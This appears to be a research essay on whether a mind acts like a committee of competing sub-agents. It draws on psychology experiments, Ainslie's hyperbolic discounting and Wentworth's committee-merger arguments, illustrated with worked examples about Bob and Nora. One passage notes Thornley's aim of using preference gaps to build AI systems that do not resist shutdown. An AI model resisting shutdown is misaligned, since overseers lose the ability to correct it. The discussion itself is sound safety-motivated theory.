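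One of the studies, from 1969, included patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia. Some of them went back to a puzzle they couldn't remember starting. They may have done so out of boredom, since they had 20 minutes to fill. But if the result is right, an unmet goal can influence what someone does without coming to mind, whereas in the 2026 proposal the losing preference regains its influence by staying in mind.

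Unfinished events can affect memory even when the person has no stake in them. Ongchoco, Wong and Scholl (2026) studied what they call a visual Zeigarnik effect, using events that people merely watch. Wong writes in *Percieving "Unfinishedness"* that an event that stops before its end affects what viewers remember, even when the memory task has nothing to do with whether the event finished. These viewers had no defeated preference, so at least some effects of unfinished events have another cause.

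### Intrusive thoughts and plans

Guilt is more like an unwanted thought than a better memory. In *Consider it done!* (2011), E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister had some students write about important tasks they still had to do, then read part of a detective novel. Thoughts about the tasks interrupted their reading more often than in a control group who wrote about finished tasks. In other studies, words connected with an unmet goal came to mind more readily, and people with such a goal did worse at unrelated anagrams.

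These effects disappeared when participants made a specific plan for reaching the goal, even before they acted on it. The plan had to be sincere, because the people whose intrusive thoughts stopped were those who later carried out their plans. In a companion paper (abstract reprinted on Bownds's blog, 2010), Masicampo and Baumeister reported that unmet goals also impaired performance on later tasks that need concentration, and that going back to fulfil the goal removed the impairment.

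Garrison (2015) found no such interference in *Investigating the Maintenance of Unfulfilled Goals Overtime*. She told some participants that they would later have to form impressions of roommates, then gave everyone a task that required them to hold back an automatic response. In both experiments, the people with the unmet goal did no worse than the others, whether they started the task immediately or after a few minutes. However, a goal an experimenter has just assigned may not matter enough to distract anyone, whereas Bob has cared about animals for years.

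The two goals a sub-agent might have predict different effects of planning. If Bob's veganism wants to be satisfied, it could stop interrupting him once he has seriously promised to donate, but if it wants his attention, the promise gives it no reason to stop. The experiments favour the first goal, but we can explain them without assuming either. Nora stops reminding herself of a dentist's appointment once it is in her diary, because she no longer needs to remember it. This wouldn't work if she never opened the diary, just as a plan doesn't help people who don't seriously intend to follow it.

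Eric Klinger's theory of *current concerns*, described in *Dispatching the wandering mind*, also explains intrusive thoughts without assuming any strategy. When a person commits to a goal, they enter a latent state that makes them sensitive to reminders of it until they reach the goal or give it up. *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* adds that these reminders can come from the person's own thoughts and can concern a failure to reach the goal. Remembering his mother's kitchen might therefore be enough to make Bob think of the chicken again.

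### Making up for a lapse

Psychologists call it *moral cleansing* when people who have done wrong, or feel that they have, try to make up for it. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves. Each student had to use either negative words such as "greedy" and "disloyal", positive words such as "generous" and "kind", or neutral words. The students could then give up to 10 dollars to charity. The "greedy" group gave 5.30 dollars on average, the neutral group 2.71 and the "generous" group 1.07. The "generous" group's low giving is an example of *moral licensing*, in which feeling good about oneself leads to behaving less well.

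These are big differences for groups of about 15 students, and later experiments did not confirm them. In 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce the licensing effect, once with a very large sample, and found no evidence of it. In 2020 Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay reported finding neither licensing nor cleansing in an online experiment.

But writing about one's faults is not much like eating the chicken. Uri Gneezy, Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász (2014) gave people a chance to gain by behaving immorally. Those who took it were more likely than the others to donate to charity afterwards, though we would expect the opposite if dishonest people were simply less generous. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) found that people who felt guilty after making a selfish offer in a bargaining game were more generous when they played again a week later. This comparison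 is weaker, since people who feel guilty may differ in other ways from people who don't.

Gneezy and colleagues also found that people behaved worse when they knew beforehand that they would be able to donate. If Bob expects to offset the chicken, he may so be more willing to eat it. The prospect of donating would then have helped his family feeling win at the table, even if we could call the donation itself a success for his veganism.

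The sub-agent view also predicts that Bob will compensate the preference that lost, rather than do good in general. In experiments by Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2011), people who felt guilty towards someone gave that person more money, but took it from a third person's share instead of their own. Guilt thus seems to concern a particular debt. Similarly, in the older work on interrupted tasks, people were less likely to return to a task if the one they did instead resembled it. Bob should then feel better after helping an animal charity than after giving blood. This is good evidence that a specific goal remains unmet, but Bob himself, rather than a sub-agent, could be pursuing it.

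### Whether a satisfied preference becomes quieter

If satisfying a preference makes it latent, Bob should be more willing to eat chicken just after donating to an animal charity. Moral licensing predicts the same thing. In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of licensing and estimated its effect at 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected the estimate for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced it to 0.18 and another to slightly below zero.

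A more recent meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues covers 111 experiments with more than 19,000 participants. The overall effect was 0.18 standard deviations, but it was 0.61 when someone had observed the good deed and only 0.14 when nobody had. With an effect of 0.61, a randomly chosen person who had done the deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 67 per cent of the time. With an effect of 0.14, the figure is about 54 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

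Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mostly about reputation. If a donation satisfied Bob's wish not to harm animals, it should make little difference whether his friends knew. The donation might well weaken his wish to look good to them, but that is a different preference from the one that lost at dinner.

Other experiments have measured satisfaction more directly. Garrison cites work in which people recognised words related to a goal quickly until they fulfilled it, and more slowly afterwards. But attempts to repeat a well-known experiment by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues (2008) have mostly failed. They used words to suggest to 98 people a general goal of being active or inactive, and let some of them satisfy it. The suggestion affected how much people thought about a later task only if the goal was still unsatisfied. Sonnleitner and Voracek (2015) found no such pattern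 with 105 German participants, and neither did Corker and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, where the effect explained at most about half a per cent of the variation between people. FORRT's *Increasing and decreasing motor and cognitive output*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists four attempts, of which three failed and one had mixed results.

### Vegetarians who eat meat

Lapses like Bob's are common. Ella Haddad and Jay Tanzman (2003) analysed American food surveys from the 1990s and found that 214 of the 334 people who called themselves vegetarians reported eating meat on the days surveyed.

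In *When Vegetarians Eat Meat* (2019), Daniel Rosenfeld and Janet Tomiyama asked vegetarians about their lapses. Some had given in at family gatherings and other social occasions, as the 2026 proposal would predict. Some felt guilty afterwards, but others were not much troubled, whereas under the proposal Bob should feel bad about whichever preference loses. The study relied on people's memories of their feelings, so it doesn't show whether those who felt guilty went on to do anything for animals.

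Eating meat can also weaken the preference against it. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked about their attitudes to animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general, and gave cows a lower moral status. Because the experimenters decided who ate what, the difference can't be explained by people who cared less about animals choosing the beef.

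If Bob responded in the same way, his veganism would be weaker after Christmas dinner and have less reason to seek compensation. The 2026 proposal allows for both weakening and compensation, so it is compatible with Bob either making a donation or taking a second helping of chicken.

### Keeping rivals out of mind

Preferences that compete for power should also try to suppress their rivals, and there is evidence that goals do something like this. In *Forgetting all else* (2002), James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski reported six studies of *goal shielding*, in which thinking about one goal makes others harder to bring to mind. In a typical test, people named some of their own goals. A computer then flashed one of those goals just before a string of letters, and they had to say whether the letters formed a word. When they were committed to the flashed goal, they were slower to recognise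 words for their other goals.

The effect was stronger in people more committed to the goal, and weaker when the other goal would help them reach it. It was also stronger when both goals served the same broader purpose. For example, running and swimming would both get Nora fit, so thinking about running should suppress swimming more than it suppresses visiting her mother. A sub-agent trying to keep its place would have a reason to do this, because swimming could replace running.

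*Inhibition in goal systems* (2008), by McCulloch and colleagues, has a less dramatic explanation. When people practise recalling some members of a category, they find the other members harder to recall, an effect called *retrieval-induced forgetting*. Someone who practises remembering "orange" as a fruit becomes worse at remembering "banana", but not drinks. If goals that serve the same purpose work like members of one category, retrieving one would suppress the others in the same way. Memories can be suppressed like this without being agents, so suppression alone is weak evidence that goals are agents.

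### The same pattern without strategy

John Atkinson and David Birch gave a mathematical theory of such changes in *The Dynamics of Action* (1970). They described a person as having many tendencies to act, which rise and fall and compete to control behaviour. The strongest one decides what the person does. If T is the strength of a tendency, it changes at the rate

dT/dt = F − cT while the person acts on it, and

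dT/dt = F while the person does something else.

Here F is the pull of the person's surroundings, and c measures how quickly acting on the tendency satisfies it. When nothing pulls on a tendency and the person isn't acting on it, F is 0 and the tendency keeps its strength. If the pull is constant, a tendency that starts at T₀ has the following strength after acting on it for a time t:

T(t) = F/c + (T₀ − F/c)e^(−ct)

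Suppose Bob arrives at Christmas dinner with a tendency of 10 to please his family and a tendency of 2 to do something for animals. The family tendency has a pull of 4 per hour and a c of 1. The smell of chicken gives the animal tendency a pull of 1 per hour. The family tendency is stronger, so Bob eats the chicken. After two hours, his family tendency has dropped to 4 + 6e^(−2), or about 4.8, and his animal tendency has risen to 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. If dinner had lasted more than about two and a half hours, the animal tendency would have become the stronger one and Bob would have stopped eating the chicken.

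The next morning, Bob's animal tendency is still 4, since nothing pulled on it overnight and he didn't act on it. An email from an animal charity then gives him a way to act. For simplicity, suppose the email exerts no pull of its own and the only competing tendency is to read the news, at 1. Bob opens the charity's website and spends ten minutes choosing a project and donating. If donating has a c of 6 per hour, his animal tendency falls to 4e^(−1), or about 1.5, and he is nearly ready to read the news.

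The losing preference has persisted, led to a different action and then weakened, as the 2026 proposal describes. Yet the equations don't refer to the future or to the goals of other tendencies. They require only that donating and refusing chicken express the same tendency, or that doing one reduces the tendency to do the other, which Atkinson and Birch call *substitution*. The model can also explain why the patients resumed a puzzle they had forgotten, since a tendency can keep its strength without a conscious memory of the task.

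The basic equations don't fit some other findings. They imply that a tendency stays at full strength forever if nothing pulls on it and the person never acts on it or replaces it, but people do get over things. They also don't explain why a plan stops intrusive thoughts before anyone has carried it out. We could say that planning is partly a way of acting on the tendency, but we would need to know why it works only when the person means to carry out the plan. Eating beef also reduced people's concern for animals, whereas in the equations a tendency never weakens just because the person did something else. We could account for this by assuming that the meal reduces the later pull of anything to do with animals. All these repairs concern how tendencies change in strength, so none of them makes a tendency an agent.

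A tendency model would fail if a preference steered Bob away from something that doesn't conflict with it now but would weaken it later, such as the vegan dinner with friends who have given up veganism and tend to win others over. We would still have to show that Bob himself wasn't protecting his principles. We would also have to show that he hadn't had a bad time at similar dinners, because Atkinson and Birch's theory includes tendencies to avoid activities that have had bad consequences. The experiments on guilt, interruption and goal shielding don't provide this evidence, because they measure how people respond to a current goal or a past loss.

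## Does one preference end up ruling the others?

Bob's conflict over roast chicken at his parents' table comes up once a year, but many inner conflicts come up every week. A preference that repeatedly conflicts with the same rival might find a way to permanently stop it from influencing what the agent does. If this happens often enough, an agent that starts with many competing preferences could end up with one that rules the others.

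### The morning after the party

A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* argues that conflict between a short-sighted and a far-sighted preference is unstable, and expects the far-sighted one to win eventually, at least in theory. The commenter's example is someone who got drunk at a party and feels terrible and unproductive the next morning. Their far-sighted preference for being productive now has a reason to weaken their short-sighted preference for having fun, for example by getting the person to commit to not drinking in future. The preference for fun has no reason to fight back, because it doesn't care enough about future parties to defend them now.

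In practice, many people keep partying for years. The commenter guesses that this is because a preference for fun is hard to suppress completely. Advertising and social cues keep reinforcing it, and it may be too ingrained to remove by deliberate effort. The preference may also stop being short-sighted, because people make partying part of their identity and social image. Someone who sees herself as the life of the party has a reason to protect next month's parties as well as tonight's.

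That last explanation limits the argument considerably. If short-sighted preferences can survive by acquiring far-sighted versions, many of adults' preferences will already have done so and will be able to defend themselves. Bob's veganism and his feeling for his family both concern the rest of his life, so neither has the advantage of looking further ahead.

The argument also assumes that the far-sighted preference is in control long enough to do something lasting. That depends on how the strength of each preference changes as the party approaches.

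### Why Nora changes her mind

The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of self-control on this question. It starts from *delay discounting*: the longer we have to wait for a reward, the less it is worth to us now. Economists traditionally assumed that the discount is exponential, so that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. Suppose Nora can have a reward of 50 now or a reward of 100 in five days. If each day of delay takes off 10 per cent, the later reward is worth 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59, to her now, so she prefers it. Delaying both rewards by the same number of days reduces their values by the same proportion, so she still prefers the later one however far away they both are.

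Ainslie argues that the discount is hyperbolic instead. The present value of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. Value drops quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose k is 1 per day, the party is worth 50 to Nora, and if she skips it she will finish a piece of work five days later that is worth 100.

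| Days until the party | Value of the party | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

With d days to go, the party is worth more when 50/(1 + d) is greater than 100/(6 + d), that is, when d is less than 4. Nora therefore plans to work while the party is more than four days away and then changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new about either option. A philosophical review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* describes the same pattern in a drinker like the writer Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and breaks them in the afternoon. His problem is how to get through the hours in which he prefers drink to abstinence.

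One solution is *precommitment*, which means acting early to remove an option or make it worse. Nora could promise to look after a friend's children that night. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Nine days before the party, working is worth about 1.7 more to Nora than going, so she would accept up to 1.7 worth of immediate effort or embarrassment to make sure that she works. If precommitting takes more than that, she won't do it for the sake of one party. This fits the commenter's remark that suppression is difficult, because suppressing a rival can benefit a far-sighted preference and still take more effort than it is worth.

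Timing also helps the short-sighted preference. Nora's preference for productivity can act first, but her preference for fun acts alone during the last four days. If the friend would let her off the promise, she can undo the precommitment as soon as she wants to.

### Personal rules as a truce

Ainslie's other solution needs no outside help. Suppose that another party, with another piece of work at stake, comes ten days after the first. Three days before the first party, Nora can judge both choices together:

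- Going to both parties is worth 50/4 + 50/14 = 12.5 + 3.6 = 16.1.
- Working both times is worth 100/9 + 100/19 = 11.1 + 5.3 = 16.4.

Nora prefers the party when she considers that choice alone, but prefers working when she considers the two choices together. Psychologists call this *bundling*. It changes her preference because the hyperbolic curve is flatter at long delays, so the later pair of rewards favours work. With exponential discounting, the ratio between the two rewards would be the same in both pairs, so adding the pairs together would never change her choice.

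But Nora doesn't have to treat the two choices as one. The plan she values most now is to go to this party and work next time, which is worth 12.5 + 5.3 = 17.8. When the next party is three days away, the same reasoning will apply, and she will go to that one too.

Ainslie argues that people predict their own behaviour from what they have just done. If Nora goes to this party, she will expect to go to the next one, so going puts her later work at risk as well. A personal rule such as "no parties while I have work due" therefore resembles a truce between countries with no court to enforce it. Each country would gain from a single breach but holds back because the breach would end the truce. Nora's truce is between her successive interests, meaning what she wants three days before the first party, three days before the second, and so on.

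She gains 12.5 − 11.1 = 1.4 by going to the first party and would lose 5.3 − 3.6 = 1.7 by going to the second. Using unrounded figures, the rule holds only if she thinks that going now would raise her chance of going next time by more than 82 percentage points. If five later choices are at stake instead of one, 24 points for each is enough, so a rule is easier to keep if it covers many occasions.

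An exception can break the rule by weakening this belief. Suppose the party is for her best friend's wedding. Nora can reasonably think that going is little evidence of what she will do on ordinary Fridays, so she can go and keep her rule. But nearly every party is special in some way. If she makes an exception for a colleague's last day, and then for the first warm evening of the year, she has good evidence that she will always find an excuse. She no longer expects to keep the rule, so she has nothing to lose by breaking it. Someone who drinks too much may likewise find it easier to give up alcohol entirely than to drink moderately, since they could argue about whether each glass counts as moderate.

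Rules also become harder to keep as the temptation gets closer. Even if Nora is certain that one lapse would end her rule, it needs to cover the following number of choices, ten days apart, for the work to win:

| Days until the party | Choices the rule must cover |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 0 | more than 1,500 |

The last figure amounts to about 42 years of parties. At the door, with the music playing, a rule of this kind is almost useless to someone as impatient as Nora. She has to stay away from the door or refuse to reconsider once she has decided. Ainslie calls this refusal suppression and distinguishes it from resolve, in which a person keeps to a rule because of what a lapse would put at risk. He considers suppression unstable because it works only while she avoids weighing the options again.

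### What experiments show about bundling

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, tested the arithmetic of bundling on 252 people online. Participants chose between a hypothetical 500 dollars now and 1,000 dollars later, and a program adjusted the delay to find roughly the longest wait each person would accept. In other rounds, each sum was split into three or nine equal instalments, and one choice covered them all. Stein and Madden kept the totals the same, whereas earlier experiments on people had offered more money in total when choices were bundled. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the effect of bundling in those experiments was hard to separate from the effect of the larger totals.

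If the formula is right, someone who would wait at most a year for the single payment should accept about a year and a half between payments when there are three, and about two and a half years when there are nine. People became more patient as the bundles grew. On average, the gap between the formula's predictions and people's choices was small and could have been due to chance, although the researchers couldn't show that it was negligible. People who began with the largest bundle were more patient overall than those who began with the single payment, which the formula doesn't explain.

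Participants in this experiment could not change their minds between instalments, so it tests whether bundling makes people patient, not whether they can stick to a bundle. Other experiments come closer to testing that. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on bundling, three of which had positive results. In two of the four, one group made a series of separate choices over several weeks. A second group was equally free to choose each time, but at the first choice the experimenters suggested that it would probably predict the rest. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series. The suggestion alone made people more patient, and the forced choice made them more patient still.

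The suggestion matters most to Ainslie because it changed only people's beliefs about how their current choice predicted later ones. But it may also have hinted at which choice the experimenters approved of. Forcing had a bigger effect, so people's own forecasts seem to limit them less than an outside constraint does.

Many temptations lead to harm later, such as a hangover or lung disease. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that, in an experiment with cigarette smokers, bundling increased the weight of delayed losses more than that of delayed gains. If this holds outside the laboratory, Nora should find her rule easier to keep when she thinks of ten future hangovers than when she thinks of ten finished pieces of work.

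In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2012) admits that the theory has gone beyond both documented fact and common sense. He writes that people experience themselves as basically one person, and that if bundling is central to forming intentions, it is surprising how few people have noticed it. In some studies of financial choices, exponential curves also fit about half of adults better than hyperbolic ones. Ainslie replies that these adults were presumably impatient in the usual way as children and have since learned to compensate. That may be true, but then neither kind of curve in an adult would count against his theory.

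Prediction is also difficult because Nora's expectations of herself can be self-fulfilling, as when she left her running shoes in the cupboard. The same rewards and impatience can therefore lead to a lifetime of sober Fridays or to none. Ainslie accepts this in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, saying that the process doesn't allow anyone to predict unique preferences from a person's earlier incentives.

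He also says there that self-control of this kind requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals, so his theory is close to the view that one agent pursues different goals at different times. But under his theory, one interest is unlikely to rule the others permanently, because an interest that is weaker today becomes the stronger one when its reward is near.

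### Paying to go round in circles

Reversals like Nora's can cost money. Suppose she holds a ticket to the party and the organisers charge a fee to cancel or rebook. The fee is due at once and counts as 1 on the scale of her values. Nine days before the party, working is worth 1.7 more to her than going, so she pays to cancel. Three days before, going is worth 1.4 more than working, so she pays again to get her ticket back. She now has what she started with, minus two fees. Like the buyer with three cars, she is a money pump, although her preferences don't form a cycle at any single moment.

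Theorists of agency often use such cases to argue that competent agents will come to act as if they had a single utility function, because any other agent wastes resources. But wasting resources doesn't automatically give an agent a reason to change. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, one commenter pointed out that an agent with cyclical preferences gets what it wants at every step, and may not care that it is losing money if it never looks beyond the next step. The commenter expected capable agents to avoid such losses because something outside them had penalised them for it. Evolution could do this to animals, and competition could do it to firms.

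Nora looks ahead, so she may notice the fees and adopt a rule. The pressure to avoid waste is therefore some reason to expect inner conflict to settle down. That doesn't mean one preference must win, because some conflicts involve no such waste.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such a conflict. Someone won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for pepperoni. He would swap plain cheese for either, and either for a pizza with both toppings. Between pepperoni and mushroom, he prefers to keep whichever he has, whereas an indifferent person would be willing to swap back and forth.

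A committee of two can describe this, but no utility function over toppings can. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushroom, and each can veto any change that makes it worse off.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom because it lowers that member's utility from 1 to 0. The second member vetoes the reverse swap. Neither objects to a move from plain to pepperoni, or from pepperoni to a pizza with both toppings. A dealer can't lead this committee through a series of trades back to where it started, because at least one trade would make some member worse off, and that member would veto it.

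Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any set of preferences that has no cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many options. He extends the argument to preferences that depend on how the agent reached its current state. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different states. The traveler can never swap one for the other, so he has no preference between them, and the committee can represent that.

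Wentworth's main example is financial markets. An efficient market offers nobody a certain profit, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because what it does depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders, who never spontaneously redistribute it. Human behaviour also seems to depend heavily on its history, so he suggests that people act roughly like committees of negotiating sub-agents. A later section discusses whether a result this general can count as evidence that the sub-agents exist.

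If Bob's mind worked like this, he would eat whatever his mother had put on his plate at Christmas dinner. His family feeling would veto sending back chicken, and his veganism would veto asking for it if he had been served lentils. In the 2026 proposal, the preference with more power would win in both cases. One reader of the post doubted that people need unanimous agreement among their sub-agents, since in people with weak self-control, groups of sub-agents seem to pull against each other. Another answered that the model makes sense if we count only the sub-agents strong enough to block a particular decision. On either view, the committee model describes a lasting conflict in which no sub-agent wins and none can be exploited.

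### Why the committee might merge

Wentworth later gave up part of this argument after Nate Soares, another theorist of agency, convinced him that a committee whose members have vetoes passes up gains they could share. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, explains how this happens. In its example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

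| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers John and David a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer it. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could agree in advance to drop these two vetoes. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, which is a complete ranking that a single agent could have.

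This agreement isn't always fair. Suppose David and John expect to share 100 pizzas. In 20 cases they will have mushroom and their last offer will be anchovy. In the other 80 they will have anchovy and their last offer will be pepperoni. With their vetoes they keep the 20 mushroom and 80 anchovy pizzas, which are worth 20 × 1 + 80 × 3 = 260 to David and 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120 to John. Without them they get 20 anchovy and 80 pepperoni pizzas, which are worth 260 to John but only 220 to David.

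The solution is to randomise the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David has a one in four chance of giving up his, decided once, when they sign. On average they now get 80 anchovy pizzas, as before, and 20 pepperoni pizzas instead of 20 mushroom ones. This is worth 280 to David and 140 to John, so both expect to gain 20.

The post generalises from this case to any committee that prefers option B to option A but has no preference between either of them and some option C. Such a committee can make a similar contract. Once no such case remains, a single utility function describes its choices. A committee that keeps signing beneficial contracts therefore ends up acting as one maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down. Which utility function it maximises depends on how the members divide the gains.

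Wentworth and Lorell list several assumptions behind this. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, so they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. That might be realistic if a designer or evolution shaped their preferences beforehand. If the members do look ahead while trading, the value of a mushroom pizza changes as time runs out or as they learn what other people are offering, so the contract would have to specify a policy, not just a fixed ranking. The argument also requires David and John to expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement.

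Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximiser. If they are right, then by this argument there should be contracts that would benefit all the traders, and somebody could earn a fee by arranging them. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as a good test, because either their model describes markets or someone can make money from such contracts.

### Must an agent with gaps in its preferences lose out?

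The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the preferences. Under his proposed Caprice Rule, an agent with several utility functions rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every function and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If the agent has mushroom and knows that it can swap for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it won't finish with mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both utility functions. It avoids the loss without deciding whether it prefers anchovy to mushroom.

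Thornley adds that an agent has no reason to change either if it doesn't foresee the second offer. It misses out on pepperoni only as someone misses out by not buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. A designer could still improve such an agent by filling in its preferences beforehand, but only with some idea of which offers will come.

Suppose Nora has no preference between working as an accountant and working as a musician, and two futures are equally likely. In one, only musicians will later be able to become accountants on slightly better pay. In the other, only accountants will later be able to become musicians on slightly better pay. If she becomes an accountant with probability p, her chance of missing an improved version of the job she has is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Giving her a fixed preference would not reduce that chance.

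Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. When someone offers David and John anchovy for their mushroom, they can't tell whether anyone will offer pepperoni afterwards. Thornley responded by treating the first swap as a gamble. If there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer, the swap could lead to pepperoni or leave them with anchovy. John likes anchovy less than mushroom, so refusing the gamble isn't clearly a mistake, and an agent could reasonably have no preference between taking it and refusing it.

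Another commenter argued that such an agent could still gain by completing its preferences, but later withdrew the objection. He came to think that the Caprice Rule amounts to choosing the best overall plan at the start and following it without reconsidering. This protects the agent from exploitation, but as far as he could tell, it also makes the agent behave just like one with complete preferences.

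Thornley conceded a different weakness. He hopes to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, so he needs the gaps to last. An agent that follows his rule doesn't need to fill them, but it also seems to have no reason to keep them, because turning a gap into a preference never leads it to do anything it now considers worse.

If the utility functions belong to sub-agents, both sides of the debate also face a problem. Suppose John agrees to swap mushroom for anchovy because pepperoni will come next. Once they have the anchovy, David has his second-favourite pizza and a reason to veto the pepperoni. A contract or the Caprice Rule would stop him only if he can't back out. Unlike a single agent, which can simply follow its plan, a committee has to make sure its members keep their word after they have got what they wanted.

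### What favours merger, takeover or lasting conflict

A far-sighted preference is most likely to take over when the competing preference is short-sighted and a single easy, irreversible act can block it. Someone who gambles online may be able to ban himself from every licensed site in one evening, before the next urge. Drinking is harder to block because friends and advertisers revive the urge and many shops sell alcohol. The result is then more likely to be Ainslie's truce, which can end suddenly even after decades.

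Two preferences can merge only if each has something the other wants. Bob's family feeling is indifferent to which groceries he buys, so it has nothing to concede to his veganism in the supermarket in return for his eating chicken at Christmas. It could make concessions at other family meals, such as letting Bob ask for a vegan birthday dinner. The two preferences would also need similar expectations about the future and a way to enforce the deal. Ngo doubts that agents can usually trust each other enough for this, which is why his coalitions keep power divided.

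Within one person, the fear of setting a precedent may be the only thing that enforces such a deal, and its strength depends on how often the choice recurs. In Nora's case, a second party ten days after the first added 1.7 in favour of working, which outweighed the 1.4 she would gain by going to the first one. A year's gap would have reduced that 1.7 to about 0.13. Christmas dinners are a year apart, so a rule about them alone would give Bob little protection against the immediate pleasure of making his mother happy. He would be better protected by a rule that covers everything he eats, because breaking it at Christmas would also put the next day's lunch at stake.

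Even a complete merger settles only the conflicts between the preferences that took part in it. If Bob has a daughter who eats only fish fingers, he will acquire new preferences that weren't part of the merger and may not fit its terms. Staying divided may also have an advantage, if the 2026 proposal is right that rival preferences keep an agent from deceiving itself about its success. Evolution could then have favoured people who never quite settle their conflicts, despite the waste.

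## Can the picture be tested?

The post *Why Subagents?* argued that a committee whose members have vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. One commenter worried that a result this general proves too much. The commenter had thought sub-agent theories made a substantial claim about the mind, and having gaps in one's preferences seemed much less than that. If we can redescribe any behaviour as a conflict among sub-agents, nothing Bob does at Christmas dinner could be evidence that he has them.

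A reply in the same discussion pointed out that ruling out cycles is a strong restriction, which most conceivable systems would fail. However, an agent with a single utility function has no cycles either, so their absence doesn't favour a committee. The reply therefore added a conjecture, without a model or data, that committees are easier to evolve. The proposed reason is that a mutation that rearranges a mind's sub-agents would still leave it free of cycles that waste resources, whereas most mutations to other kinds of mind would introduce them.

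### Counting the sub-agents behind a choice

Economists have worked out how much behaviour several preferences can explain. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) starts from a *choice function*, which lists what someone picks from every possible menu. A single ranking explains the list if and only if the list satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that removing options the person didn't pick never changes what they pick.

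One of their examples, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, breaks this condition. Suppose Nora orders chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Adding a dish she doesn't order has reversed her choice between the other two.

Two sub-agents can reproduce this. A cautious one prefers chicken to steak, an adventurous one prefers steak to chicken, and both rank frog's legs last. If the adventurous one decides whenever frog's legs are on the menu and the cautious one decides otherwise, Nora orders as described. But a single agent could do the same. Nora may want steak only from a skilled kitchen, and frog's legs on the menu may be a sign of one. Kalai and colleagues credit Amartya Sen with the idea that a menu can convey information in this way.

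They then ask how many rankings we need to explain a person's choices if a different ranking may govern each menu. For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. To see why, take any option b that the person doesn't pick from the full menu. For every other option, make a ranking with that option first and b second. Whenever she picks something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. Whenever she picks b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and a ranking with a missing option first makes b the best one available.

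As the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice functions that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings tends to zero. With 20 options, the bound in the proof implies that fewer than two choice functions in a thousand can be explained with fewer than 19 rankings. A theory that adds a sub-agent whenever one is needed can therefore explain any possible choice. Kalai and colleagues accept that an explanation means less the more rankings it uses. They also call their approach crude, because the explanation of the restaurant example is appealing partly for its simple rule about when each ranking applies.

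The smallest number of rankings can also differ greatly from the number of motives. If someone always takes the second-largest of 16 slices of cake, so as not to look greedy, the method needs four rankings. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale may be balancing just two opposed motives, but with 100 candidates the method needs more than 40 rankings, because it lets only one ranking govern each choice and so can't represent a compromise.

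### Weights that change with the menu

Other models let several selves contribute to every choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied such models, including ones where the menu can affect how the selves' utilities combine. They found that without a limit on the number of selves, these models typically yield no testable predictions, even if the researcher knows exactly how the utilities combine.

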